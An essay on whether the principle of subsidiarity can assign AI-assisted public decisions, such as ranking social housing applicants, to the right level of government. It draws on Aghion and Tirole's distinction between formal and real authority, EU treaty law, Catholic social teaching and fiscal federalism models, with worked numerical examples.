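# Subsidiarity in AI Decision-Making and Whether It Can Withstand Centralization

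## What subsidiarity means when an AI system takes part in a decision

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level competent to make it, so the town comes before the state, and the member state before the European Union. Catholic social teaching gave the principle its classic statement in 1931, and European governments wrote it into treaty law in 1992. Both assumed that people, or bodies made up of people, would decide at every level. Public authorities have since begun to use AI systems to rank, screen and recommend. Can the same principle determine which level these systems, and the decisions they shape, belong to? And would that assignment last if the centre, the larger unit that contains the others, had the more capable system and could better coordinate decisions across many places?

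Havering Council, which governs a London borough with more applicants for social housing than homes, launched a scheme in September 2025 that allocates homes by points and recognises applicants who have lived in the borough for four of the last six years. Inside Housing's *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations* describes a related job, placing homeless households in temporary homes. Staff search spreadsheets for the 20 households that best match each property, weighing bedrooms, medical needs, children's special educational needs and how much rent each household could top up. This takes a caseworker about three hours per property, and thousands of people are waiting. An AI tool called Domus is being trialled to do the matching.

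Suppose the town installs a system that reads and ranks every application, and a housing officer offers the next flat to the household at the top. Who decided? The officer signed the offer, but the council chose the criteria, a company, perhaps outside the town, trained the model, and a legislature passed the law they all act under.

### Four parts of one decision

Decision authority, the right to settle a matter, comes apart here into four pieces, and each can sit at a different level:

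1. settling the individual case (this household gets this flat);
2. configuring the system (the criteria, their weights, the instructions to the model);
3. supplying the underlying model;
4. making the rules for its use.

Homelessness services in St. Louis, Missouri, have a similar division of labour. Federal policy requires communities to consider vulnerability when they ration housing. The St. Louis community adopted two scoring questionnaires to do this. Caseworkers then decide who gets which help, and they have some discretion to depart from the scores. In an experiment reported in *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire answers of 1,584 households to language models, AI systems that produce text in response to text. The model compared two households at a time and chose which should get the scarcer, more intensive help. After it had compared about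 40 per cent of all possible pairs, an algorithm turned its choices into a complete ranking.

The researchers did this twice with each of two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement between a model's two runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 for Llama and from 0.03 to 0.48 for DeepSeek, depending on the group of households. Agreement with the main score that St. Louis had adopted was slightly negative for Llama in every group and slightly positive for DeepSeek. The runs varied too much to attribute much of that difference to the supplier.

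A smaller test in the same study is better evidence that the supplier matters. Eight models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Google, chose between households in ten pairs. When they saw only a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again, seven tended to favour the household with the better prospects, while GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always favoured the one at greater risk. Social policy has long been divided over whether to help the neediest or those most likely to recover with help, and American homelessness services officially prioritise the most vulnerable. A town could change that priority just by switching software suppliers. These models are old by late 2026, and a stronger one would probably be more consistent, but its priorities might still differ from the town's. The study's instructions did not specify a principle for ranking households. A council that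 writes its own principle into the instructions, and tests whether the model follows it, takes back part of the decision that the supplier would otherwise make by default.

Configuring the system also involves hidden choices. A model comparing households in pairs may put A before B, B before C, and C before A. No ranking can satisfy all three judgements, so the algorithm must override at least one, and a family's place on the list can depend on which. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of the St. Louis records and hospital triage, measured how often three small models made circular judgements like these and how closely their final lists matched from one run to the next. Llama made circular judgements least often on all four datasets. Qwen produced the most repeatable lists on all four, but it also made circular judgements most often on three of them.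 Collecting more comparisons made the final list more repeatable without making the underlying judgements more consistent. Whoever configures the system is therefore choosing which kind of unreliability to accept, and an officer who sees only the finished list cannot tell that this choice was made.

The rules for use determine whether an officer may rely on such a list and what an applicant can find out about it. Although the officer would still formally make the decision, Amandeep Bains, writing in Local Government Lawyer about homelessness applications in England, fears that AI could turn the procedure into "an empty formality".

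### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal has formal authority, and an agent investigates and recommends a project. Several projects look alike at first, and at least one would do serious harm, so neither party wants to choose without information. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and each can raise their own probability through effort.

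A principal who knows the projects picks the one that is best for her, worth *B*. If only the agent knows, he proposes his own favourite. She accepts it, since on average it is worth *αB* to her and any choice of her own would be a guess. The number *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the agent's favourite serves her. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

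The second term is the rubber stamp. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* the agent decides and the principal signs.

Here the town is the principal and the ranking system is the agent. If officers look into one case in ten for themselves and the system always has a recommendation, then *E* is 0.1, *e* is 1, and the system settles nine cases in ten, even though the council's right to overrule it has not changed. If *α* is 0.9, the town still gets 91 per cent of what it would get from fully investigating every case, and it saves most of the officers' time.

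In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal keeps investigating until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − *αe*)*B*, so she investigates less as the agent becomes better informed (a higher *e*) and as its aims come closer to hers (a higher *α*). A town will therefore lose more real authority to a good ranking system than to a bad one, and the loss is hard to resist because the town acts sensibly at every step. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the factors that shift control to the subordinate, and a housing office with thousands of people waiting has both. They give the example of an outside member of a thesis jury who waits for the thesis to arrive before getting involved, and by then can usually only accept it.

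The analogy is imperfect. Their agent has interests of his own, but a ranking system need not have any, so *α* can simply stand for how well its list serves the aims the town would have pursued, given time. The relevant interests are those of the supplier, which may, for instance, find it cheaper to sell one model to every customer. A housing officer is also never quite as ignorant as the uninformed principal. A caseworker who has met the family may see at once that the list is wrong about them. Aghion and Tirole describe something similar in a footnote, where a principal who cannot judge the projects herself may still insist on evidence that a proposal is not one of the harmful ones. In a housing office, this would mean refusing to sign without reasons that someone could check.

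The model also applies when the lower level of government makes the recommendations. One of the paper's own examples has a supranational authority as the principal and a country as the agent. Towns have long had real authority over matters that a state could lawfully have taken over, because they had local knowledge that the ministry lacked. A central AI system with access to the town's records raises *E*, which reduces the town's share of real control, (1 − *E*)*e*, without any change in the law. Agents in the model also put in less effort the more the principal interferes, so *e* should fall as well, because a town that expects the ministry to overrule it has less reason to gather information. Centralization therefore has to mean the movement of either formal or real authority to the centre, including movement that leaves the law unchanged.

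### From Pius XI to Leo XIV

Pope Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), a papal letter on the social order. He thought industrial individualism had destroyed the guilds and associations that once stood between the person and the government, leaving the State "overwhelmed and crushed" by the tasks they used to carry out. His remedy was to leave smaller bodies whatever work they could do, and he considered it an injustice for a larger and higher body to take that work from them. The higher body exists to help the members of society and must never "destroy and absorb them". He expected that the State, once free of lesser matters, would be better at the things only it can do.

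Under this wording, the smaller body keeps a task if it *can* do it, even where a larger one might do it better. If the principle instead assigned each task to the best performer, it would give every decision to whoever had the strongest model. European law combines both tests, letting the Union act only where member states cannot sufficiently achieve an objective and the Union can achieve it better.

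Subsidiarity has sources besides Pius XI. The chapter *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* also covers German federalist and liberal theories of the state, and the Virginia Plan of 1787, which would have let the American national legislature act where the separate states were "incompetent". According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, the Parliament proposed a version in a draft treaty of 1984. The Single European Act, signed in 1986, applied the idea to environmental policy without using the word. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, extended it to every field outside the Community's exclusive powers. The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in 2007, added a mention of regional and local government.

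The European principle concerns only public authorities, while the Catholic principle, as Pius XI described it, concerns associations of every kind. This difference matters for AI because the supplier of a town's ranking model is usually a company. If real authority over housing passes to that company, no higher tier of government has gained power. The European principle divides work among tiers of government, so it gives no grounds for objecting to the transfer, but Pius XI's version could.

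Pope Leo XIV has since applied the principle to AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. *Quadragesimo Anno* had marked the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers, and Leo XIV signed his own on the 135th, 15 May 2026. The date links AI to the factory, as another change in how people work that unsettles who is able to do what.

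In the housing case, the duty to help without absorbing applies differently to different parts of the decision. The ministry is helping if it supplies a model the town could never have trained and leaves the criteria and the offers to the town. If the ministry builds its own criteria into the model, it has absorbed the decision, even though a town officer still signs the letter.

### Whether the assignment lasts

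Even if everyone divided the four parts correctly when the system went live, the division could still break down in two ways. First, conditions might change so that the town can no longer do its part. Subsidiarity then requires moving the decision. Pius XI allowed for this in the encyclical, conceding just before he stated the principle that many things small associations once did are now possible only for large ones. Second, authority might shift upward while the town is still competent, because its officers stop checking the list or because the ministry starts checking it.

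Only the drift is a failure of the principle, but an outsider would have trouble telling the two apart, and one can turn into the other. Officers who have not ranked applicants by hand for five years may no longer know how. If so, the test of competence favours the ministry, and the principle justifies a transfer that it should have prevented. An assignment that is right today may therefore need to include a way to keep the town able to do the work.

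There are good reasons to favour the centre, and one is capability. London councils asked LOTI, their shared innovation office, to look for good uses of AI in housing because, according to LOTI's *AI Opportunities in Housing Services*, a council may lack the capacity to find them alone. The British government runs a programme, described in Local Digital's *Use AI to improve local services*, to build and spread AI tools for councils, advise them on suppliers and make it easier to share data between levels of government. A larger body can spread the cost of specialists and testing over many towns, and it sees more cases. The result may be a capability gap, a difference in how well the centre's system and the town's system do a task. Councils can also pool their efforts without handing the work to the centre, since the same programme helps them share tools they developed themselves.

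The other reason is coordination. A rule like Havering's, which favours applicants with four years' residence, makes sense for one borough. If every borough has one, a family that has recently moved may rank low both where it lives and where it came from. Each council's choice affects people outside its borough (a spillover), and together the choices cause a loss that no council intended. A central body with access to all the registers might avoid this. Under the economist Wallace Oates's decentralization theorem, local provision is at least as good as uniform central provision when there are no spillovers and no savings from centralizing, but housing in a large city clearly has spillovers.

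These two reasons apply more strongly to some of the four parts of the decision than to others. Capability mainly justifies letting the centre supply the model. Coordination can also justify central control over configuration, because the residence rules that clash are part of it. As long as the town can do the job, neither reason justifies a ministry choosing between two families on the town's list.

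## Setting the standard of competence

Whether the town is competent to make a decision depends on the standard used. On the threshold reading of subsidiarity, a lower level keeps a decision if it performs well enough. On the comparative reading, it keeps the decision only if the centre would do no better. Both readings leave the decision with a capable town when the ministry is slow and ill-informed. Once the ministry has the better system, the threshold reading still leaves the decision with a capable town, but the comparative reading moves it to the ministry.

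Suppose the town's ranking system puts 92 per cent of households in the right place, the law requires 90 per cent, and the ministry's system reaches 91. The town keeps the decision on both the threshold and the comparative reading. Then the ministry replaces its model and reaches 97 per cent. The town's list is no worse than before, so the town keeps the decision on the threshold reading, but it loses it on the comparative reading.

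The comparative reading therefore makes the town's authority depend on something outside its control, because the town would have to match every upgrade the ministry bought. The threshold reading has the opposite fault of ignoring how well the ministry performs. At 92 per cent, the town keeps its authority whether the ministry reaches 97 or 99.9, even though the town's lower score means more families in the wrong place on a list.

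Both readings have respectable support. Pius XI's wording sets a threshold. So does the first of two meanings in the Council of Europe's *Definition and Limits of the Principle of Subsidiarity*, under which a higher authority may step in only so far as the lower one has proved incapable. The political philosopher Føllesdal (1998) defines the principle comparatively in *Survey Article*: powers stay with the lower level unless moving them up would bring "higher comparative efficiency or effectiveness". He also suspects that people agreed on the principle "only by obfuscation".

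Even Føllesdal's definition can be read as setting a threshold. Da Silva (2023) reports in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers* that Føllesdal allowed that the condition might require central action to be necessary, not just more effective. Da Silva also warns that a presumption in favour of the local level may not decentralize anything if it is easy to overcome. Requiring the centre to win by a set margin could make it harder to overcome. The ministry's 97 per cent would take the decision from the town if the margin were three points, but not if it were ten. Someone would still have to choose the margin, because the word "subsidiarity" doesn't specify one.

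### The two halves of the European test

Article 5(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) allows the Union to use a power it shares with the member states only if the proposed action meets two conditions. The first is a threshold, requiring that the member states cannot "sufficiently" achieve the action's objectives, whether at central, regional or local level. The second is comparative, requiring that the Union can "better" achieve them "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

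The Union has to pass both halves of the test. CVCE's *Protocol (No 30) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (1997), an earlier set of rules for applying the test, made this explicit. According to one account in *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties*, the comparison is made only after the member states have failed the first half, and it includes the option of no Union action. With a required minimum of 90 per cent, the three rules assign the housing decision as follows.

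| Town's system | Ministry's system | Threshold alone | Comparison alone | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 91% | Town | Town | Town |
| 92% | 97% | Town | Ministry | Town |
| 88% | 97% | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry |
| 88% | 85% | Ministry | Town | Town |

In the last row, the comparative half of the test keeps the work from moving to a ministry that would do it even worse than the town, which a bare threshold would allow. The phrase about scale or effects narrows the test further. If the ministry does better because it sees every town's cases, that is arguably an advantage of scale, but the argument is much weaker if the ministry has simply bought a better product that the town could also buy.

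The European test protects the town at 92 per cent only if that level counts as sufficient, and the treaty sets no figure. The Council of Europe study lists "sufficiently" and "better achieved" among the treaty's imprecise, subjective terms.

A deeper difficulty is that someone must first state the objective. Davies (2006) argues in *Subsidiarity* that the European test takes the centre's goal for granted and settles only who should carry it out. He imagines a proposal for a single European contract code, meant to make cross-border deals as simple as domestic ones. The obstacle is the difference between national laws, which no state can remove alone, so every state fails the first half of the test, however good its contract law. By the same reasoning, he says, subsidiarity gives no reason against making English the language of the Union.

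A ministry could make a town fail the test of competence by changing the objective, without changing any model. If the objective is accurate ranking, a town that ranks households with 92 per cent accuracy passes. The same town would fail even at 100 per cent accuracy if the objective were to give identical households the same priority everywhere in the country, because other towns rank differently. Uniformity may sometimes be a good objective, but the ministry should have to argue for it, because once a town has accepted it, the result of the test is already settled.

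The objective also determines how many places have to fail before central government can take over. *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* gives the example of common minimum rules on the presumption of innocence, where a single state unable to adopt them would defeat the objective. Suppose thirty towns reach 90 per cent accuracy and one small town reaches 80. If the objective is that every applicant in the country should face a system at least 90 per cent accurate, the small town's failure could justify taking the work from all thirty-one. If the ministry judges each town separately, it takes over the work only in the small town.

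### What self-government is worth

Davies's objection holds only if a local system can be worth keeping for reasons other than how well it serves the centre's goal. Føllesdal (also spelled Follesdal) surveyed five justifications of subsidiarity in 1998. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) also sets out five and groups them under liberty, efficiency and justice. The contrast between efficiency and liberty matters most here.

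According to the economic argument from efficiency, a public service belongs with the population that benefits from it, because local government can fit the service to that population more cheaply. The centre may overrule local governments if it can coordinate better, or if some towns take the benefits without paying their share. A town therefore keeps its authority only as long as it remains the efficient choice.

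Under the liberty arguments, the town keeps its claim to decide even when another body would perform better. One version, which grew out of the American debates over the federal constitution and the fear of tyranny, is that people should be free to make choices that harm nobody else, and that small governments able to block central decisions protect that freedom best. Taking part in local politics may also teach people to govern and form civic virtue. Montesquieu argued that the common interest is easier to see in a small place. An older version comes from Johannes Althusius, an early modern Calvinist thinker who based political authority on agreements among communities. He did not expect those communities to share the same ends, so he wanted each protected from the others.

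Davies says national schools and laws stay close to the people who live under them, come from a country's history, and hold people together because they are shared. A test that measures only progress towards the Union's goal gives none of this any weight.

In these arguments, the town has no value apart from the people in it. Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, treats the interests of individuals as the foundation of all the theories he reviews. Valuing self-government for itself can therefore only mean valuing it regardless of how well each decision turns out.

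How much the gap of five percentage points should count depends on the part of the decision. A better model cannot determine whether a flat should go to a family that has waited nine years or to one that left a shelter last month, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about that. The figure of 92 per cent makes sense only after someone has decided what "the right place" on the list is. The case for self-government is therefore strongest in setting the criteria. Applying them to a thousand households is much more like measurement, and there the gap is harder to dismiss.

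### Avoidable errors

For every thousand households, the town misplaces eighty and the ministry would misplace thirty, so a rule that leaves the decision with the town results in fifty more errors. All the residents share the benefits of local control, but the errors harm families who needed a flat and may care very little which tier of government ranked them. This is the best argument against the threshold reading, and a defender of the town has to answer it.

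The defender might reply that residents consent to the risk of error. They know that a distant office could be more accurate, but they prefer to run their own affairs, just as people often prefer to manage their own money even if they aren't especially good at it. This reply works when the people who accept the risk are roughly the people who bear it. Someone who manages their money badly loses their own, but in the town, a mostly housed majority accepts errors on behalf of a minority that is not housed, and newcomers may have had no vote when the council adopted its scheme. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli recall James Madison's warning that the fewer people it takes to make a majority, and the closer together they live, the more easily they can oppress the rest.

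Contestability is a better reply, since it can reduce the number of errors. A family can go to the town hall with a councillor and find the officer. If local challenges correct half of the town's eighty errors, forty remain. If a remote appeals office corrects only one in ten of the ministry's thirty, twenty-seven remain, and the gap shrinks from fifty to thirteen. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the comparison should count the errors left after appeal. The reply fails where people cannot see the error, as when a family that should have been twelfth is placed fortieth and gets no sign that anything went wrong. Some harm is also done before an appeal begins, and a ministry could open a good appeals desk in every town.

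Towns also learn by deciding. Councillors who set criteria and then meet the families affected find out what the criteria do, and a country whose towns still know how to allocate housing has people who can notice when the ministry's model goes wrong. A town can claim this benefit only if its people really decide, because officers who sign whatever list the machine produces learn nothing from it. The town should also have to show that it is learning. If it is still at 92 per cent after five years, learning will have done little to justify the harm to families misplaced in the meantime.

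The most effective reply is that the town can often avoid the errors without giving up the decision. The second meaning of subsidiarity in the Council of Europe study, from the Latin *subsidium* (help), gives the higher authority a duty to make the lower one more capable. If the ministry lends its model and the town runs it on the town's own criteria, most of the fifty errors may disappear while the town still decides. The objection remains strong only where the centre cannot share its advantage, for example because the advantage comes from seeing every town's register at once, or where the town refuses the help. On refusal, Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli note that Canadian courts consider whether provinces are *able* to deal with a problem, and ask what the centre should do about a province that is able but unwilling. A town that turns down a better model without giving a reason has a much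 weaker claim to its 92 per cent than a town that was never offered one.

All these replies fail when basic rights or grave harm are at stake. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli point out that defenders of apartheid long used the Althusian tradition of subsidiarity to justify South Africa's separate "homelands", and that Europe's experience of Nazism included local abuse of power. Follesdal writes that the versions of the principle that most protect local authorities lack "quality control" over how those authorities treat individuals. He finds the versions that put persons first easier to justify, but concedes that they support local control less strongly. The more a town bases its claim to self-government on what it does for people, the more the town has to show how people fare under it.

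An overall score can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose that 100 of the thousand applicants are disabled, and that the system misplaces 40 of them and 40 of the other 900. It is right in 92 per cent of all cases, but in only 60 per cent of cases involving disabled applicants. Although the Catholic account of subsidiarity otherwise protects small bodies, it allows the state to intervene when a particular class suffers.

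The legislature can intervene without taking over the whole list. It can require 90 per cent accuracy for every group, or forbid certain placements outright, and leave the rest to the town. But some single errors can get a person killed, such as housing a woman two streets away from the violent partner she fled. The comparative reading is right for those decisions, so if the ministry's system catches more of these cases and the town cannot borrow it, the ministry should make the check.

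### What a written standard must specify

A standard of competence has to begin by defining what it measures. "Ninety per cent accurate" has no clear meaning until the standard identifies whose criteria define a correct ranking. If the council may lawfully set its own priorities, the test should use them. Otherwise, the ministry's model will score higher simply because it applies the ministry's priorities. The test should measure what the town delivers after appeals, since capacity the town doesn't use doesn't help applicants, and the results should be separated by applicant group.

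The next step is to set the minimum and a rule for changing it. A ministry that raises the minimum to 95 per cent as soon as its own system reaches 97 per cent is in effect applying the comparative reading. Never raising it would be no better, because what people can reasonably accept rises with what is possible. A sensible rule would require a reason for any increase, based on harm to applicants, and would give towns time and help to meet the new minimum.

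Setting a minimum also requires deciding who bears the burden of proof. If reviewers check 200 of the town's cases at random and find 184 correct (92 per cent), the true rate could be anywhere from about 88 to 96 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Narrowing the margin to two points either way takes about 700 cases, more than a small town may have in a year. Often, then, neither the town nor the ministry can prove whether the town meets the standard, and the result depends on who bears the burden. Follesdal puts it on whoever wants to centralize.

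EUR-Lex's *Protocol (No 2) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2016) offers a partial template. It requires a detailed statement with each proposed law, and any claim that the Union can do better must be supported by qualitative and, wherever possible, quantitative indicators. It does not explicitly require indicators to show that member states fall short. A ministry with a strong AI model can meet this kind of requirement with a page of benchmark scores, so a standard for AI should also require equally firm evidence that the town's own performance is inadequate.

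Føllesdal's survey treats the question of who should judge competence as open, and theories of subsidiarity differ sharply on it. Althusius would give the smaller units a veto, while the Catholic version can leave interpretation to the centre. Burbidge (2017), in *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, sees a contradiction in the principle itself, which appeals to local bodies' ability to decide for themselves but relies on a higher-order account of which level should decide. Davies doubts that the European Court of Justice can be neutral, because it is a Union institution and knows the Union's purposes far better than the states'. The European Parliament cites a 2021 finding that the Court had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. For the housing list, a panel appointed jointly by the towns and the ministry would be fairer than either alone, provided that it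 set the measure of competence before anyone ran the systems.

Finally, the standard needs a rule for review, including how decisions return to the local level. The 1997 protocol called subsidiarity a "dynamic concept", under which central action could grow when circumstances required it and shrink or stop when it was no longer justified. *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* notes that under Germany's constitution, powers do not return to the states automatically when the grounds for federal action disappear, and the federal level has discretion over whether to give them back. With AI, the grounds can disappear quickly, because a town may be able to buy next year a system that only the ministry can run today. A yearly review may also cover a model that is no longer in use, so a change of model by either the town or the ministry should trigger a new test. A town that no longer makes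 the decision also has no current cases to show its competence, so it will fail every review for lack of evidence unless the standard leaves it a share of the work or lets it rank households in parallel with the ministry.

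## Testing which level should hold the decision

The comparative half of the European test requires someone to work out whether the centre would do better than the towns. Economists who study fiscal federalism, which is how levels of government divide taxes and services, add up what residents lose under each arrangement and choose the one with the smaller loss. The total includes no value for self-government itself, so anyone who thinks it has one must add it separately.

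### Oates's theorem

Oates's 1972 decentralization theorem concerns a public good that benefits only the people of the place that provides it, such as a park nobody travels to. Oates assumes that any given amount of the good costs the same whether the central or the local government provides it. He also assumes that each local government provides the efficient amount for its own residents, meaning that no change could help one of them without harming another. Under these conditions, local provision is at least as efficient as central provision of any uniform amount.

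The proof compares local provision with any uniform amount set by the centre. In towns where that amount happens to be best for the residents, local provision does equally well. In every other town, local provision does better. Across all towns, the centre can therefore at most match local provision, and it does worse whenever two towns want different amounts.

Each assumption matters. If a town's park also serves people next door, the amount that suits the town is too small for the country. If the centre can build parks more cheaply, the saving may outweigh the benefit of tailoring them to each town. And a council that neglects some residents isn't providing the efficient amount.

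The assumption that the centre must provide a uniform amount matters most. If the centre could choose a different amount for each town, it could copy every local choice and do as well as local control. With any spillover between towns, it would do better, because it could correct for the spillover while still tailoring the amount to each town.

Oates knew this and made central decisions uniform by definition. Breton reports in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure* that Oates, in a 1972 footnote, treats a central government that reproduces the local amounts as equivalent to a federal system with one decision-making unit for each place. Breton finds this unconvincing, and it would be misleading for AI systems. A ministry that stores a separate setting for every town on its own server can change all of them overnight, so formal authority is at the centre whatever the settings are today.

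Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two better reasons to expect uniformity. A central agency has trouble finding out what people in each place want, and even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give one area more than another. An AI system that reads every town's records might help the agency learn what people want, but the political pressure would remain.

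These are claims about how governments behave, and Breton gives counterexamples. Canada's federal government pursues different fisheries policies on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts, and French prefects adapt national policies to local conditions. Breton concedes more to the economist Paul Seabright's weaker claim that centralized systems *tend* to be more uniform than decentralized ones. If the evidence supports only this tendency, an assessor has to find out how uniform a particular ministry would be.

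### Four towns and one setting

Suppose four towns of equal size use AI to rank housing applicants. Each council chooses, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much waiting time should count relative to urgent need, and the four councils want 2, 4, 6 and 8. A town's loss is the square of the distance between the setting it gets and the one it wants, so a miss of 3 counts nine times as much as a miss of 1.

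If the ministry runs one system with one setting, its best choice is the average, 5. That setting is off by 3, 1, 1 and 3 for the four towns, so the average squared error is 5. No system applies its setting perfectly, and the ministry's system adds an error of 1, for a total loss of 6. The towns' own systems use the right settings but are weaker, and add an error of 3. Because the towns' rules differ, some families who move between them rank low in both places, and this coordination loss adds another 1.

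| Average loss per town | One central system | Four local systems |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the setting each town wants | 5 | 0 |
| The system's own error | 1 | 3 |
| Coordination loss | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

Local assignment has the lower total loss, by 2. Adding the first two rows is valid if a system's mistakes fall evenly on both sides of its setting. More generally, the towns should keep the decision as long as the loss from ignoring local differences (here 5) exceeds the capability gap plus the coordination loss (here 2 + 1).

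The average doesn't show that the towns would disagree. The towns that want 4 and 6 would each lose 2 under the ministry's system and 4 under their own, so they have good reason to hand the decision over. The towns that want 2 and 8 would each lose 10 under the ministry's system. A vote of the four councils would therefore end in a tie, although local assignment is clearly better overall. The four towns also don't all have to use the same system. If the two middle towns join the ministry's system and the outer two stay out, the average loss falls to 3.5, even if the coordination loss stays at 1 for everyone.

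The result is very sensitive to uniformity, which accounts for five of the centre's six points. A ministry that gave every town exactly the setting it wanted would have a total of 1, but much smaller adjustments would be enough to beat the towns' total of 4. If it moved each setting only a quarter of the way from 5 towards the town's wish, to 4.25, 4.75, 5.25 and 5.75, the loss from local differences would drop from 5 to about 2.8 and the total to 3.8. This assumes that such small variations would bring back none of the coordination loss. An assessor who assumes textbook uniformity when the ministry would in fact make modest local adjustments could easily give the decision to the wrong level.

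### How large a spillover has to be

The four-town example assumes a coordination loss. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate built a model in which the loss follows from how much people in one place care about services in another. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) summarises their result. Local provision is better when spillovers are weak, because the gain from fitting services to each place exceeds the loss from underprovision, and central provision is better when spillovers are strong.

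In an early version of the model there are two districts with equal populations. A resident of district *i* whose taste for public services is *λ* has the utility

(1 − *λ*) ln *x* + *λ*[(1 − *κ*) ln *g*ᵢ + *κ* ln *g*ⱼ],

where *x* is private consumption, *g*ᵢ is the level of services at home and *g*ⱼ the level in the other district. The logarithms mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The spillover parameter *κ* runs from 0, where people care only about services at home, to ½, where they care equally about both places.

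Everyone has income *y*, and a unit of services costs *p* per resident. Let *m*ᵢ be the average taste in district *i*. A local government that counts only its own residents chooses

*g*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ(1 − *κ*)*y* / [(1 − *m*ᵢ*κ*)*p*].

A central government that must provide the same level in both districts chooses

*g* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)*y* / (2*p*).

The local level of provision falls as *κ* rises, because more of what people value lies outside the district and each council hopes to benefit from what its neighbour spends. The central level doesn't depend on *κ*, since the centre counts benefits wherever they fall. Greater spillover therefore makes local provision worse but doesn't affect uniform central provision. If the districts have the same average taste, the two arrangements are equally good at *κ* = 0 and central provision is better at any higher value. If their tastes differ, local provision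 is better at *κ* = 0. It may remain better at every value of *κ*, or central provision may be better above some critical value.

Suppose the average tastes are 0.2 and 0.4. Without spillovers, the districts spend 20 and 40 per cent of their income on public services, while the centre would spend 30 per cent in both. The critical *κ* is then about 0.23. At that value, the districts spend only about 16 and 34 per cent, and the loss from underprovision equals the gain from matching spending to local tastes.

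A spillover above the critical value still may not justify moving the decision. Agrawal and colleagues describe the standard alternative, a matching grant, in which the centre pays a fixed share of whatever a local government spends. The share should increase with the spillover. With two identical districts in Besley and Coate's model, a grant covering the share *κ* of the cost leads each district to choose the efficient level, as long as it treats the national tax that pays for the grant as fixed. In the housing case, the ministry could pay part of the cost of every household a town accepts from outside, and leave the list to the town.

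More spillover doesn't always strengthen the case for centralization, either. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) also compares local provision with a uniform central level, but assumes that residents benefit from their own district's spending plus a fraction *α* of their neighbour's. A slight rise in *α* benefits residents in proportion to their neighbour's spending, so it favours whichever arrangement spends more in total. The centre usually spends more, but where spillovers are small and the value of extra services falls slowly, a district with a strong taste for services may spend so much that the total is higher under local provision.

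Suppose that one district values services twice as much as the other, and that the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount provided. Without spillovers, the districts spend 1 and 4, a total of 5, while the centre spends 2.25 in each, a total of 4.5. Raising the spillover *α* from zero to about 0.05 widens the local advantage only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, and raising it further shrinks the advantage. Koethenbuerger also proves that more spillover can widen the local advantage only where local provision is already better, so this effect never justifies taking a decision away from the centre. An assessor should still not count every sign of spillover in the ministry's favour, particularly when one town provides a great deal and its neighbours benefit.

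### When the centre can treat places differently

Besley and Coate's main contribution was to drop the assumption that a central government must provide the same services everywhere. A well-meaning central planner who can vary services by district can do at least as well as local governments, because it can fit services to each place and also correct for spillovers. If local provision is ever better, it must be because central decisions are made by representatives looking after their own districts rather than by such a planner.

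In the model, each district elects one representative to a central legislature. Everyone in the country pays the same tax, whatever their district receives. A random draw determines which representative holds power, and the winner gives weight *μ* to their own wishes and 1 − *μ* to the other's. At *μ* = 1, the winner ignores the loser, as when a bare majority shares out the budget among its own districts. At *μ* = ½, the representatives cooperate fully.

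Neither kind of legislature gives voters the spending they want. Two identical districts with an average taste of 0.3 and no spillover would each spend 30 per cent of their income if left alone. With *μ* = 1, the district in power gets services worth 60 per cent of one district's income and the other gets none. With *μ* = ½, the division is fair, but voters in each district anticipate the compromise. Because the other district will pay half the cost of anything they obtain, they elect someone who wants more services than they do, and each district ends up with 46 per cent instead of 30.

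Oates's comparison would be a tie here, because identical districts lose nothing from uniformity. In Besley and Coate's model, local provision is better until *κ* passes a critical level, which is higher when the legislature is less cooperative. With these numbers, that level is about 0.23 for the cooperative legislature (the same as in the earlier example, by coincidence) and about 0.34 for the uncooperative one. Large spillovers favour central provision because they worsen local underprovision and reduce conflict at the centre, where a representative whose voters care about services next door has less reason to underfund the neighbouring district. At *κ* = ½, residents with the same tastes want the same things wherever they live, so it no longer matters how cooperative the legislature is.

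The analysis of districts with different tastes had to rely partly on simulations. In every simulation, a critical level of spillover again separated the two regimes, and this level was higher when the districts differed more. Oates's rule of thumb therefore still holds, but for a different reason. Differences between districts count against centralization because they give representatives more to fight over, even if services don't have to be uniform.

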